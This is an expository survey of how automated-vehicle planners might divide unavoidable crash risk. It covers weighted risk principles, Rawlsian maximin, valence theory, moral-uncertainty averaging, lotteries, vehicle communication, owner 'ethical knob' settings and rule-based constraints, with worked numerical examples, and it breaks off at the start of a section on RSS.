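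This is encouraging, but it partly shows that the planner reduced the quantity it was built to reduce. The simulated accidents are a more independent check, although the researchers scored them with the same harm model. In those accidents, total harm to people outside the car was similar with the ethical and selfish planners. The researchers attribute this mismatch with the risk results to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of accidents.

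The simulated road users did not react to the car, so the researchers left out the responsibility principle. They also did not test how different weights changed the outcome. A more important limitation for crashes with several vehicles is that the planner combines the risks of several collisions only for its own occupants. Its risk estimate for someone in a neighbouring car can therefore omit a second impact from a third vehicle. In the chain of three braking cars, that impact could determine which manoeuvre does less harm. The planner also estimates risk from the car's perspective, and *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) finds that risk generally looks different from other road users' perspectives.

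### Whether the principles belong together

Kirchmair and Paulo (2023), in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, object that the planner uses principles out of context and that these principles can conflict. Rawls, for example, proposed priority for the worst-off as a principle for a society's basic institutions, where the comparison is between whole lives, and it is not obvious that the same reasoning applies to half a second of braking. Manoeuvres A and B illustrate the conflict, since minimising total harm favours one and distributing harm equally favours the other.

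A planner can combine conflicting principles without being incoherent, because its weights settle the conflicts. But those weights do not come from the original theories. A utilitarian who minimises total harm would give equality no weight, while someone who gives strict priority to the worst-off person would not let any number of small benefits to others outweigh that person's risk. Whoever chooses the weights therefore has to justify them separately.

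The planner's designers do not appear to have published a direct reply, but Geisslinger defends combining principles by showing that each can lead to bad choices when used alone. A planner that only equalized risk would choose certain, maximum harm to two people over a 10% chance of slight harm to one of them, because the two would face the same risk. A planner that only minimized the greatest possible harm would choose certain harms of 0.6 and 0.5 over a 50% chance of a harm of 1.0 to each person. A planner that only minimized total risk would choose a 50% chance of a harm of 1.0 to one person over a 50% chance of a harm of 0.6 to each of two people, which some would consider unfair.

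These cases are good reasons not to rely on a single rule, but they do not show that a weighted sum is the right alternative, because the equal weights used in the tests still select C over D.

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp want a social consensus to set the weights and the maximum acceptable risk. Geisslinger's dissertation therefore uses a survey to calculate weights from each participant's nine two-way choices. This takes some of the judgement away from engineers, but someone still has to select the principles and write the questions. Kirchmair and Paulo also came to emphasise public choice. In their later book, reviewed by Hölzer (2025) in *Enter Technico*, they argue that "we the people have to decide who to save".

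### Risk as a limit during training

Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, apply the same principles through reinforcement learning. They train a controller called EthicAR with a reward for driving well and a separate cost for endangering people. The cost combines the average risk, the average gap in risk between people and the greatest harm, using the same formulas as the Munich planner.

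Instead of fixing an exchange rate between reward and cost, they set a limit η on the expected cost and train the controller to maximise

expected reward − λ × (expected cost − η)

The training program raises λ while the cost exceeds the limit, η, and lowers it when the cost is below η. Designers therefore set η rather than λ, and η largely determines how much reward the car gives up for safety. Li and Okhrin compare limits of 0.6, 0.75 and 1.0.

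A limit on expected cost is also weaker than a ceiling on each person's risk. If nine drives each have a cost of 0.1 and a tenth drive has a cost of 5, the average is 0.59, so the controller meets a limit of 0.6 even though one drive was very dangerous.

The controller chooses a target speed, a sideways position and how long to take to reach them, and ordinary steering and speed controllers carry out the plan. Because dangerous moments are rare, the training program replays them more often than uneventful ones. Li and Okhrin trained the controller on 1,300 scenarios recorded in US traffic and tested it on another 75. They compared it with a version whose risk penalty covered only its own car, and with a standard controller that had no risk penalty.

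| Controller | Risk to others, limit 0.6 | Risk to others, limit 1.0 | Risk to own car, limit 0.6 | Risk to own car, limit 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (no limit) | 0.398 | 0.398 | 0.082 | 0.082 |
| Selfish | 0.099 | 0.119 | 0.041 | **0.025** |
| Ethical | **0.071** | **0.099** | **0.029** | 0.031 |

Most of the reduction in risk to others came from including any risk term in the objective. Even the selfish controller reduced that risk by about three quarters at the stricter limit, probably because avoiding collisions to protect a car's occupants also avoids hitting other people. The ethical controller, which counted everyone's risk, reduced it further. At a limit of 0.6 the ethical controller was also safer for its own occupants, but at 1.0 the selfish controller protected them slightly better.

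Li and Okhrin also trained a simpler controller without a memory of past observations. With a limit of 0.6, its ethical version imposed more risk on others than its selfish version did, an average of 0.213 compared with 0.158. The training method can therefore matter more than whose risk the designers include in the objective.

In one test, the car followed a cyclist on a two-lane road with dense oncoming traffic. The standard controller tried to overtake with a small gap, while EthicAR stayed behind. This is a useful improvement in ordinary driving, but the tests do not isolate situations in which every manoeuvre may kill someone, so they provide little evidence of how EthicAR would divide unavoidable harm.

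The driving reward also contains judgements about harm. It subtracts 10 points for a collision with a vehicle, 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, and 15 for leaving the road. These penalties do not depend on speed or on how many people are in the other vehicle. If only these penalties counted, the car would hit an occupied vehicle rather than leave an empty road. The separate risk cost may outweigh them, so designers have to examine both to understand a fatal choice.

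### Leben's Rawlsian algorithm

In *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017), Derek Leben tries to derive a rule for dividing harm from a fair agreement instead of choosing weights. The philosopher John Rawls imagined people agreeing on principles of justice in an "original position", where nobody knows who they will turn out to be. In Leben's algorithm, the car estimates each person's probability of survival under each action, then selects the action that a self-interested person would accept from that position.

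Leben follows Rawls in assuming that this person would use maximin. The lowest survival probability is 0.90 under manoeuvre A and 0.76 under manoeuvre B, so the car chooses A. If two actions are equally bad for the worst-off person, the algorithm compares the next-worst-off, a refinement called leximin.

A car that follows leximin can still sacrifice many people to raise the lowest survival probability slightly. Suppose one manoeuvre will certainly kill one person and leave five others unharmed, while another will spare that person but give each of the five a 99% risk of death. The lowest survival probability is 0 in the first case and 0.01 in the second, so the car chooses the second, even though this raises the expected number of deaths from 1 to 4.95.

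Keeling's reply, *Against Leben’s Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017), questions whether people in the original position would choose this rule. His argument uses the Archimedean property, a standard assumption in decision theory. If death is worse than a broken leg, and a broken leg is worse than no injury, the property implies that someone should prefer a sufficiently small chance of death, with no injury otherwise, to a certain broken leg. A person using maximin rejects that gamble however small the chance of death, because death is its worst outcome.

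If someone behind the veil has an equal chance of being any of the three people, their risk of death is 10% under manoeuvre A and 8.7% under manoeuvre B. A self-interested person would therefore choose B. The economist John Harsanyi used similar reasoning to argue that people in such a position would maximise average welfare.

Keeling also points out that Leben's algorithm differs from Rawls's theory in what the parties are choosing between. Rawls's parties divide primary goods, which are things that people want whatever their plans in life. Leben's parties choose between gambles on survival. Survival is a primary good, but it is less clear that a probability of survival is one.

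A defender of A can compare individual complaints instead of using the original position. Person 1 can complain that B adds 0.14 to their risk. Persons 2 and 3 can each complain that A adds 0.09 to theirs. The strongest single complaint is therefore against B, but the two complaints against A add up to 0.18. The disagreement is about whether complaints from different people should be added together, and a more accurate risk estimate would not resolve it.

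Leben's algorithm spares designers from tuning weights, but they still exercise judgement in choosing maximin and in deciding to compare chances of survival. If a car compared only those chances, it would rate a manoeuvre that paralysed someone for life as equal to one that left them unharmed.

### Claims and valences

*Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2020) develops ethical valence theory, in which everyone in or around the car has a claim to safety that is stronger the more a collision would injure them. Each person also has a valence, a ranking of how much society would want the car to protect someone like them. A "moral profile" then determines how the car balances its passengers against people outside.

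The paper's illustrative ranking puts child pedestrians first, followed by elderly pedestrians, child passengers, elderly passengers, adult pedestrians and adult passengers. Evans and colleagues based it on surveys of public preferences. They do not recommend it as the correct ranking, and they acknowledge that German ethics rules would forbid using age.

They describe two profiles. Under "risk-averse altruism", the car protects the person with the highest valence unless this puts its passengers at severe risk. Under "threshold egoism", it protects its passengers unless this puts someone with a higher valence at severe risk. A risk is severe if the change in speed exceeds a threshold, such as 7.78 m/s for a frontal collision between vehicles or 6.94 m/s for a pedestrian.

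In one example, a car carrying three people can hit a child pedestrian, another car or a wall. At an initial speed of 15 m/s, a car with the altruistic profile hits the child and one with the egoistic profile hits the wall. At 7.5 m/s, the choices reverse. The profile names are therefore misleading at high speed, because each profile gives up its first priority when the danger to the other side becomes severe.

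The options may differ very little in expected harm. In the paper's example at 15 m/s, hitting the wall has an expected harm of 12.64 for the car's occupants, while hitting the child has an expected harm of 12.57 for the child. These values combine the change in speed with a factor for vulnerability, so they are not probabilities. The altruistic car still hits the child, because hitting the wall would put its passengers above the threshold.

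A small error in the predicted speed can also reverse the choice. Under the altruistic profile, a wall impact with a speed change of 7.7 m/s is acceptable, but one of 7.9 m/s is severe. The car could therefore hit the child instead of the wall, even though the wall impact at 7.9 m/s would be only slightly worse for its passengers.

The number of people matters less in this ranking than it would in a total, because the ranking depends on who has the highest classification. A car carrying a child and an elderly person therefore ranks above one carrying a child and two younger adults. Some contractualist philosophers would welcome a ranking that does not add up claims, but others would find it hard to explain to the family of an additional victim.

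Evans and colleagues present valences and profiles as ways for humans to control the decision. The theory still requires judgement in at least three settings: the ranking, the profile and the severity thresholds. Age can affect the decision twice. An elderly person's fragility strengthens their claim, while a society that prefers to save the young may give that person a lower valence. Designers would have to check that this double use was intentional.

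### The helmet problem

An objective that doesn't rank people by age or status can still penalise those who protect themselves, as in Goodall's example of motorcyclists with and without helmets. Suppose the vehicle must hit one of two riders, and the one with a helmet would have a 30% chance of dying and the one without a 45% chance (both figures are invented). The vehicle will hit the helmeted rider whether it minimises the total risk, the risk to the worst-off person or the gap in risk between the riders. A 40% ceiling on any one person's risk has the same result, because it rules out hitting the rider without a helmet.

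Taking responsibility into account can reverse the result. If riding without a helmet is treated as misconduct and r is greater than one third, the car counts the unprotected rider's risk as less than 30% and hits that rider instead. Evans and colleagues object that this would look like punishment for breaking the law. Responsibility is also an odd reason to hit that rider, since not wearing a helmet makes a crash more deadly for the rider but usually does not cause it.

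Designers could instead leave helmets out of the harm estimate. They would then be making the judgement when they choose which facts the estimate may use, rather than when they choose the formula for combining risks.

The effect on behaviour may be smaller than the example suggests. With these figures, a helmet reduces the risk of death in every crash by a third, so a rider would be safer without one only if wearing it raised their number of crashes by more than half. If collisions that force a choice between riders almost never happen, the incentive to ride without a helmet would be negligible. The fairness objection would remain, because the person hit would still have been selected for taking a sensible precaution.

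Evans and colleagues suggest that surveys of public acceptability could help decide how a vehicle should account for motorcyclists' helmets. Such surveys could show which policy people would tolerate, though most respondents would probably not be motorcyclists.

### Averaging moral theories or drawing lots

Designers who cannot decide between the principles might give each a probability of being correct and choose the manoeuvre with the best average score. Philosophers discuss this as a response to moral uncertainty, and Bhargava and Kim applied it to automated vehicles in 2017. If p is the probability that minimising the total is right, and 1 − p the probability that the worst-off rule is right, the expected moral cost of a manoeuvre is

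p × total risk + (1 − p) × largest risk

At p = 0.6, A has a cost of 0.22 and B has a cost of 0.25, so the car chooses A. It switches to B when p exceeds about 0.78.

However, designers could describe the first principle just as well using average risk instead of total risk, because the two always rank manoeuvres in the same way when the number of people is fixed. With average risk in the formula, the car switches to B only when p exceeds 0.91. At p = 0.85, it would therefore take B if the formula used total risk, but A if the designers had divided that total by three.

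The moral theories do not specify a common scale, so designers have to supply one. They also have to choose p, which works like the weights in the Munich planner. Calling a weight a probability explains what it is supposed to represent but gives no evidence for its value, though the label may help a team state its disagreements openly.

A lottery appeals to people who think everyone deserves a chance. Rasmussen's 2012 paper on whether probabilities should count describes the view that fairness may require a coin toss when someone must choose between saving one person and saving many. If a car tosses a coin between killing one person and killing five, each person has a 50% chance of survival, but the expected number of deaths is three, compared with one if the car always saves the five. A weighted lottery that saves the five with a probability of five sixths reduces the expected number of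 deaths to about 1.7.

Lotteries are more attractive when the total risk is the same whoever loses. Suppose the car has three versions of manoeuvre B, each giving a different person a risk of 0.24 and the other two a risk of 0.01 each. If it chooses among them at random, all three people face the same risk before the draw, about 0.087, which is lower than the 0.10 each would face under A.

After the draw, one person faces a risk of 0.24 and the others are almost safe. Someone who cares about equal chances could accept this, but someone who cares about the worst-off person during the crash would still prefer A. Designers would have to decide whether to judge fairness before or after the draw.

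They would also have to decide which manoeuvres to include in the lottery. A lottery between C and D would be pointless, because everyone is safer under D. A fair coin toss between A and B would still divide the risk unequally, giving person 1 a risk of 0.17 and the other two a risk of 0.055 each.

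## Other vehicles that see the risk differently and react

All these rules for dividing harm assume that one car estimates everyone's risk and then decides what happens. In a multi-vehicle emergency, several drivers and controllers may be deciding at the same time. They have different information, the same collision harms the people in their vehicles differently, and each may react to what the others do.

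Suppose two automated cars approach each other head-on in the middle of a narrow road, and each can swerve to its own left or right. If both go right or both go left, they pass safely. Otherwise they collide. Both cars may have the same cost function, counting everyone's safety equally, but it gives neither a reason to prefer one side. If each picks a side at random, they collide half the time. They need a convention, such as always swerving right, or a way to communicate.

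### Risk from the other side of the collision

In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues examine how much risk depends on whose information a planner uses. For example, an automated car might overtake a slower vehicle through its blind spot and cut in ahead of it. The automated car calculates a low risk using its own plan, but the other driver doesn't know that plan and may face a higher risk. Severity can also differ between vehicles. If the front of one car hits the driver's door of another, the people in the second car are usually hurt more.

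For each other road user i, the planner calculates a risk Aᵢ from the automated car's side, using the car's uncertainty about where i will go. It also estimates a risk Bᵢ from the other side, using i's uncertainty about where the car will go. The controller then minimises one of three costs:

egoistic: Jₑ = (w ÷ N) × Σ γAᵢ

altruistic: Jₐ = (w ÷ N) × Σ γBᵢ

collective: J_c = (Jₑ + Jₐ) ÷ 2

Here N is the number of other road users, w is the weight given to risk relative to the car's other objectives, and γ sets how much each step of the plan counts. The sum covers all N road users and every step of the plan.

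Suppose a car can either pass a cyclist closely or move out towards an oncoming vehicle. With invented figures, passing closely gives A = 0.01 and B = 0.10 for the cyclist, and A = B = 0.02 for the oncoming vehicle. Moving out gives A = 0 and B = 0.02 for the cyclist, and A = B = 0.05 for the oncoming vehicle. With w and γ set to 1, the egoistic cost is 0.015 for passing closely and 0.025 for moving out, so a car that minimises egoistic cost passes closely. The collective cost is 0.0375 for passing closely and 0.030 for moving out, so a car that minimises collective cost moves out.

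The collective cost is the sum of all these risks divided by 2N, so it ranks manoeuvres by total risk, regardless of how that risk is distributed.

Tolksdorf and colleagues simulated 683 scenarios, made up of 547 at T-junctions, 71 merges and 65 recorded on a US motorway. They ran each scenario once with the egoistic cost and three times each with the altruistic and collective costs, for low, moderate and high uncertainty about the automated car's movements. In one T-junction scenario, the egoistic car turned left before an approaching vehicle arrived, while the altruistic and collective cars stopped and let it pass.

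Compared with the egoistic cost, the collective cost reduced each other road user's risk cost by 8.4% to 22.3% and raised the automated car's by 7.5% to 8.7%. The altruistic cost had the worst total. It put the automated car at much greater risk without consistently making others safer than the collective cost did.

Considering other people did not always slow the car down. In one merge, the collective car accelerated into a narrow gap when others could predict its movements well, but slowed and joined further back when they could not. Across all the merges with low uncertainty, it travelled 94.2 m on average, slightly further than the egoistic car's 92.6 m.

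The study gives good evidence that a planner can lower its own risk while raising the risk to other people. It gives much less evidence about crashes, partly because the other vehicles followed fixed paths whatever the automated car did. Surprising a driver on a real road is dangerous in large part because the driver may brake late or swerve. In the study, another driver's uncertainty could change the automated car's score and plan, but not how that driver moved.

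The researchers also set other road users' uncertainty by hand, giving everyone in a scene the same level, because models of what drivers expect from an automated car are at an early stage. They adapted a severity model based on kinetic energy, and they expect that their changes understated the differences between the two sides. Readers can therefore learn little from the results about a collision between, for example, a lorry and a cyclist.

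The most serious omission for a fatal multi-vehicle situation is that the costs exclude collisions between other road users. If the automated car swerved and forced a driver into a third vehicle, that collision would not add to the cost of swerving. The scenarios were also ordinary turns, merges and motorway driving, and did not isolate cases in which every manoeuvre might kill someone.

### How a driver's reaction changes the best manoeuvre

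In the example of the three braking cars, a human driver's reaction time can determine whether a collision is avoidable. With gaps of 12 m and 10 m, car 2 could avoid both neighbours because car 3 began braking 0.8 s after car 1. If a person instead drives car 3 and brakes 1.5 s after car 2's brake lights come on, and therefore 2 s after car 1 starts to brake, car 3 needs 73.3 m to stop rather than 49.3 m. The two gaps would have to total 40 m for all three cars to stop safely, but they total only 22 m, so a collision is certain.

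Car 2's braking can also affect how quickly car 3's driver responds. Braking at 4.46 m/s² instead of 5.34 m/s² gives car 3 an extra 6 m, which it covers in 0.3 s at 20 m/s. If the gentler braking looks less urgent and delays the driver's response by more than 0.3 s, car 3 has less room to spare than it would with the harder braking, even though a planner that treats the response time as fixed would rate the gentler braking as safer.

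Over months, drivers may also learn that automated cars accept extra risk to protect others, and some may start cutting in front of them more often. A simulation with fixed paths cannot show whether this would cancel the benefit of the collective cost. A designer might reasonably respond by making the car less accommodating, but choosing how much less requires predicting human behaviour as well as judging whose risk matters.

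### Whether cars have to communicate

Sidorenko and colleagues argue in their 2023 paper that "vehicles must be cooperative for ethical driving". Car 2 needs to know its neighbours' importance weights and when they start braking, as well as the physical data they broadcast. Regular status messages could carry most of this, while car 1 would announce its emergency braking in a separate warning.

The researchers calculate that, with warnings repeated every 100 ms and under their assumptions about radio losses, car 2 should allow about 140 ms and car 3 about 160 ms for the necessary messages to arrive. This leaves a 1% chance that the messages don't arrive in time.

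Such a quick warning could remove many dilemmas altogether. With gaps of 7 m, the cars were 2 m short of the space they needed, and each 0.1 s of delay adds 2 m to car 3's stopping distance. If car 3 had started braking at 0.7 s instead of 0.8 s, car 2 could just have avoided both neighbours. If cars 2 and 3 had started at 0.14 s and 0.16 s, any deceleration from about 4.3 to 6.0 m/s² would have worked. (This ignores the time that the brakes themselves take to respond.)

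The strongest reason for vehicles to communicate may therefore be safety rather than ethics. In the Halmstad University interview, Sidorenko calls the effect of cooperation on overall safety surprisingly large. In *Cooperative Driving*, Lo Cigno and Segata consider safety and efficiency arguably the only reasons that could justify a special effort on communication between vehicles.

The claim that cars must communicate to act ethically seems too strong. A car can measure speeds and gaps with its own sensors, estimate a neighbour's mass and braking capacity, and minimise expected harm. Its decision may be less well informed without communication, but that does not make it unethical. The claim is more convincing when two cars must carry out a joint plan, as in the head-on encounter, because sensors cannot reveal what another car is about to do.

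In their 2024 paper, Sidorenko and colleagues outline how to design a protocol for such joint plans. For the plan with braking times agreed in advance, they require that

expected harm with the agreed plan ≤ expected harm with immediate full braking

and the calculation includes cases in which the plan breaks down. If only car 2 receives the warning in time, it brakes gently as agreed while car 3 continues at full speed. If only car 3 receives it in time, car 3 waits for the agreed moment, and car 2 brakes fully as soon as its own warning arrives. If both warnings arrive late, both cars brake fully on receiving them.

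Waiting longer makes it more likely that both cars receive a warning, but leaves them less road in which to react. If each car has an independent 3% chance of missing a message, both receive the first one 94% of the time. Allowing for a second attempt raises this to 99.8%, but a car at 20 m/s travels 2 m in the extra 0.1 s. The second attempt helps less if the same obstacle, such as a lorry between the cars, blocks both messages. Asking for a confirmation does not remove the uncertainty, because the confirmation can also get lost.

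The requirement applies to total harm, so the agreed plan may still be worse for one of the cars. The people in that car would have a reason to reject the plan or send false information. In the earlier example with gaps of 5 m and 7 m, hitting car 1 was only slightly less harmful in total than being hit by car 3. Car 1 could make car 2 brake hard instead of hitting it by overstating its importance weight by less than 10%. A digital signature can show which vehicle sent a message, but not whether that vehicle carries two people or has good tyres.

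Cars driven by people may not transmit any data. Automated vehicles and roadside sensors could detect these cars and share their positions, and *Cooperative Safety Intelligence in V2X-Enabled Transportation* (2025) surveys research on such shared sensing. But a car's position does not show when its driver will notice the danger, and the driver cannot follow an agreed plan that only the automated cars have received.

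Manufacturers would also need to agree on a common measure of harm, which Sidorenko and colleagues do not supply. Suppose cars 2 and 3 can carry out either plan P or plan Q together, but a mixture of the two leads to a severe crash. If one manufacturer measures harm by speed difference and the other by its square, car 2 may carry out its part of P while car 3 carries out its part of Q. For joint manoeuvres, a crude measure that every car uses could therefore be safer than two better measures that lead cars to choose different plans.

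### When owners choose how far their cars protect them

Even accurate messages and a common measure of harm would not remove conflicts of interest. Suppose each owner can choose an impartial setting, which minimises total risk, or a self-protecting one, which minimises the risk to the car's own occupants. Two cars with one occupant each get into an emergency, and only one car can still act. Either car is equally likely to be the one that can. That car can accept a 20% risk of death for its own occupant, or avoid this by imposing a 50% risk on the other car's occupant. The table uses these invented figures to show each owner's overall risk of dying.

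| | B impartial | B self-protecting |
|---|---|---|
| **A impartial** | A 10%, B 10% | A 35%, B 0% |
| **A self-protecting** | A 0%, B 35% | A 25%, B 25% |

A and B are each 10 percentage points safer with the self-protecting setting, whatever the other chooses. But if both choose it, each faces a risk of 25% instead of the 10% they would face if neither did. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which the best choice for each individual leaves everyone worse off.

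The result does not depend much on the exact numbers. The two settings lead to different choices only when protecting the car's occupant adds more risk to the other person than it removes from the occupant. So if each owner is equally likely to be the occupant or the other person, both are worse off when both protect themselves.

However, owners are not always equally exposed. If A drives a lorry, B's self-protecting manoeuvre might put A at a risk of only 1% instead of 50%. The lorry driver then faces a risk of 10.5% if both vehicles are impartial, but only 0.5% if both protect their own occupants. A rule requiring impartiality would reduce total deaths but increase this driver's risk. Pedestrians and cyclists have no setting to choose, so they can only gain if vehicles are impartial.

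### The case for a mandatory setting

Gogoll and Müller argued in 2017 that governments should prevent this prisoner's dilemma by requiring the same setting in every automated car. Bracanović reports in *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* that Gogoll and Müller expect even people who would choose a moral setting to switch once they realise that selfish owners are taking advantage of them. They therefore want an industry standard that binds manufacturers to one maxim: "Minimize the harm for all people affected!"

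Pan (2022), in *Autonomous cars*, summarises a numerical example in which three people travel in two cars. Selfish settings lead to 1.5 expected deaths, compared with 1 under the mandatory setting. These figures follow if one car carries two people, only one car's occupants can survive, and each car's occupants are equally likely to survive when both cars protect their own. The mandatory setting always saves the car with two people. Someone equally likely to be any of the three has a one in two chance of dying under selfish settings and one in three under the mandatory setting.

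The argument is less persuasive for someone who always travels alone in their own car. In this example, that person has a one in two chance of dying under selfish settings but is certain to die under the mandatory one. They might still benefit overall if they walk, cycle or ride with friends often enough. The claim that a mandatory setting is in everyone's interest is therefore harder to defend than the claim that it would save lives.

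A mandatory setting could also lead to more deaths if it discouraged people from using automated cars, a concern that *The Ethical Knob* (Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, 2017) raises. Surveys suggest that many people want others to have impartial cars but would prefer a protective one for themselves. Suppose automated cars have half the death rate of human drivers, and a mandatory setting lowers their rate by another 1%. The setting would then cause more deaths than it prevented if it led more than about 1% of buyers to drive themselves instead. Because fatal dilemmas are so rare, the real benefit may be far below 1%, and a correspondingly smaller loss of buyers would cancel it.

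Bracanović objects to a mandatory setting on moral rather than practical grounds. He argues that it takes away people's autonomy when lives are at stake and treats whoever dies merely as a means of saving others. He thinks a majority vote would not make this right. He compares the setting to the philosopher John Harris's "survival lottery", a thought experiment in which doctors kill a randomly selected healthy person and use the organs to save several patients. Utilitarians often reject such schemes because of the fear they would spread, and Bracanović thinks the same reasoning counts against a mandatory setting.

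The doctors need the healthy person's organs, whereas when a car swerves away from three people towards one, the outcome would be better if that one person were not there. This weakens the comparison, because it is less clear that the car uses the person as a means. Bracanović also says he is not trying to settle how much fear a mandatory setting would cause. Ordinary traffic already kills people who happen to be in the wrong place, and a rule that lowered everyone's risk might reduce fear.

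Any mandatory setting would need legal authority. Germany passed an act on autonomous driving in 2021, but *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (Kirchmair, 2023) refers to its "(non-)regulation" of moral dilemmas.

### The case for an ethical knob

Contissa and colleagues explore letting the passenger set an "ethical knob" before the journey. The simplest version has altruistic, impartial and egoistic settings. A more detailed version gives the passenger's life a weight of x and another person's life a weight of 1 − x, and the car multiplies each weight by that person's probability of death.

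In the example, x is 0.6, so the car gives the passenger's death a weight of 0.6 and the other person's a weight of 0.4. Swerving has a 0.5 probability of killing the passenger, and continuing has a 0.9 probability of killing the other person. The weighted risks are 0.30 for swerving and 0.36 for continuing, so the car swerves. If the other person's probability of death falls to 0.7, the weighted risk of continuing drops to 0.28 and the car continues, although an impartial car would still swerve.

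In general, the car protects its passenger unless the other person's probability of death is more than x ÷ (1 − x) times the passenger's. That ratio is 1.5 at x = 0.6 and 19 at x = 0.95. At x = 0.95, the car would kill someone for certain to spare its passenger a 10% risk of death. Contissa and colleagues doubt that this would be lawful and want each legal system to limit how selfish the setting can be. If the knob allowed an illegal choice, they would hold both the passenger and the manufacturer liable.

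A limit would also weaken the prisoner's dilemma. In the emergency with risks of 20% and 50%, the larger risk is 2.5 times the smaller, so a car protects its passenger only if x is above about 0.71. If the law capped x at 0.6, every owner could choose the maximum and the cars would still act impartially in that emergency. They would depart from impartiality only when the risk to the other person was between 1 and 1.5 times the risk to the passenger. This seems a reasonable compromise if many buyers would reject a strictly impartial car.

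Contissa and colleagues defend the knob mainly on legal grounds. A human driver who kills someone to escape death may have a defence of necessity. A programmer is not in danger, so it is doubtful whether that defence covers a choice made in advance about strangers. It may cover a passenger who sets the knob to protect their own life, although the passenger might still have to pay compensation. Contissa and colleagues also expect insurers to charge more for selfish settings, which would discourage people from choosing them, but wealthy owners could more easily afford to shift danger onto others.

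Bracanović objects that other people have not agreed to die for the passenger. He also expects personal settings to cause the most deaths, since most owners would probably choose to protect themselves. The knob's defenders can answer that human drivers already make such choices, but a driver reacting in panic is different from an owner who chooses the setting at home and keeps it for every journey.

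The ethical knob also does not settle much of a multi-vehicle decision. When the passenger is safe and only other people are in danger, the knob's setting makes no difference. Contissa and colleagues want the car to minimise deaths in that case. They find the rule of favouring the worst-off person counterintuitive when it is applied to chances of death, but someone other than the passenger has to choose between the two rules.

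### Cars with no ethics setting

Bracanović rejects both options and recommends cars with no programmed rule for choosing one life over another. He accepts that a mandatory setting would save more lives, but he thinks the moral damage would outweigh that benefit. He also expects cars with no setting to cause fewer deaths than cars with selfish settings.

This would prevent a car from selecting victims by age or number, but the car would still have to respond to an emergency, and its response would affect who gets hurt. In the three-car example with gaps of 5 m and 7 m, always braking as hard as possible means car 3 hits car 2 and car 1 escapes. Designers can choose full braking because it is simple and predictable, without comparing lives, but they can also work out beforehand which neighbour it tends to endanger.

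## Rules and limits in place of a score, and the laws that supply them

A car that always brakes as hard as possible follows a rule instead of comparing outcomes. Designers can write other rules, such as a ban on swerving into a cyclist whatever harm the swerve would prevent. Such rules resemble deontology, the view that some acts are wrong even when they have better results, while a cost function that adds up harm resembles consequentialism, the view that only results matter. Rules can need much less information than a score, because the car may not have to predict anyone's injuries. But designers have to decide what the car does when it cannot obey every rule.

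### Duties written as constraints

The engineers J. Christian Gerdes and Sarah Thornton translate these two views into the parts of a controller. A duty becomes a constraint, and anything the car may trade against other aims becomes a term in the cost. Their basic cost is

J = C₁ × Σ (path error)² + C₂ × Σ (change in steering angle)²

where a high C₂ makes the car steer gently and tolerate some deviation from its path. Designers could add a third term for hitting a pedestrian and give it an enormous weight. Gerdes and Thornton prefer a constraint, partly because weights of very different sizes can make the calculation unstable and produce abrupt commands. A sum also obscures the fact that avoiding the pedestrian comes first, however sharply the car has to steer.

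They then adapt Asimov's laws into three ranked rules. An automated vehicle should not hit a pedestrian or cyclist. It should not hit another vehicle, unless avoiding this would break the first rule. It should not hit any other object, unless avoiding this would break either of the first two. To follow these rules, the car only has to classify what is around it, which its sensors can do fairly well. It has no duty to intervene in other people's collisions.

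Gerdes and Thornton accept that the car might cause expensive damage to spare a pedestrian a minor injury. The ranking would even require the car to hit a full minibus head-on if that were the only way to avoid brushing a cyclist at walking pace.

They treat traffic laws as costs, because human drivers routinely weigh them against other aims. In their simulations, an object blocks the car's lane on a two-lane road with a shoulder. When both lane boundaries are hard constraints, the car stops behind the object and stays there, making the obstacle longer for everyone else. When crossing a boundary only adds a cost, the car can pass through the opposite lane if there is no oncoming traffic. Where it cannot see far enough ahead, designers can raise the cost of crossing the centre line so that it uses the shoulder instead.

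If every manoeuvre hits someone, no plan satisfies the constraints. For such cases, Gerdes and Thornton use soft constraints, with penalties ranked in the order of the three rules, and acknowledge that this brings back a consequentialist comparison. The ranking does not help the car choose between two pedestrians, or between a car with one occupant and a car with four. It is also unclear whether the middle car in a chain of three breaks the second rule when the car behind runs into it.

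### Ranked objectives

A lexicographic objective ranks costs strictly. The controller first minimises the most important cost, keeps only the manoeuvres that achieve that minimum, then minimises the next cost among those, and so on. The name comes from dictionaries, where the second letter of a word affects its position only among words with the same first letter.

In the following invented example, the car ranks the risk to a cyclist first, the risk of hitting a vehicle second and traffic law third.

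| Manoeuvre | Chance of hitting the cyclist | Chance of hitting a vehicle | Breaks a traffic law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | 0 | 0.90 | No |
| Cross the solid line | 0 | 0.30 | Yes |
| Swerve right | 0.05 | 0 | No |

The first two manoeuvres pose the same risk to the cyclist, so the car compares their risks of hitting a vehicle and crosses the line. Traffic law never affects the decision. If the car instead minimised a weighted sum of the two risks, it would swerve right if hitting the cyclist counted less than six times as much as hitting a vehicle.

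The result depends on an exact tie in the risk to the cyclist. If crossing the line carried even a 0.1% chance of hitting the cyclist, the car would brake in its lane despite a 90% chance of hitting a vehicle. Designers can prevent this by treating small differences in risk as ties, but the car's choice may then depend on options it would never take.

Suppose the tolerance is 0.01, and three manoeuvres have a 0, 0.008 and 0.016 chance of hitting the cyclist and a 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 chance of hitting a vehicle. The car keeps the first two, because their risks to the cyclist are within 0.01 of the lowest, and chooses the second because it is less likely to hit a vehicle. If a parked van blocks the first manoeuvre, the second has the lowest risk to the cyclist. The third is then within the tolerance, and the car chooses it because it is the least likely to hit a vehicle. The cyclist's risk doubles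 from 0.008 to 0.016, even though the van blocked only a manoeuvre that the car had already rejected.

A ranking is still easier to discuss than a set of weights, because anyone can read the order and object to it. But the tolerance works like a weight, and designers have to justify it in the same way.

### What Responsibility-Sensitive Safety requires

In 2017, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye published Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules. Under these rules, a car must not hit another from behind, cut in recklessly or insist on its right of way. It must take care where it cannot see, and it must avoid a collision if it can do so without causing another. The designers prove that, within their model, no collisions would happen if every road user obeyed the rules.

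Formulas make the rules precise. The minimum gap behind another car is

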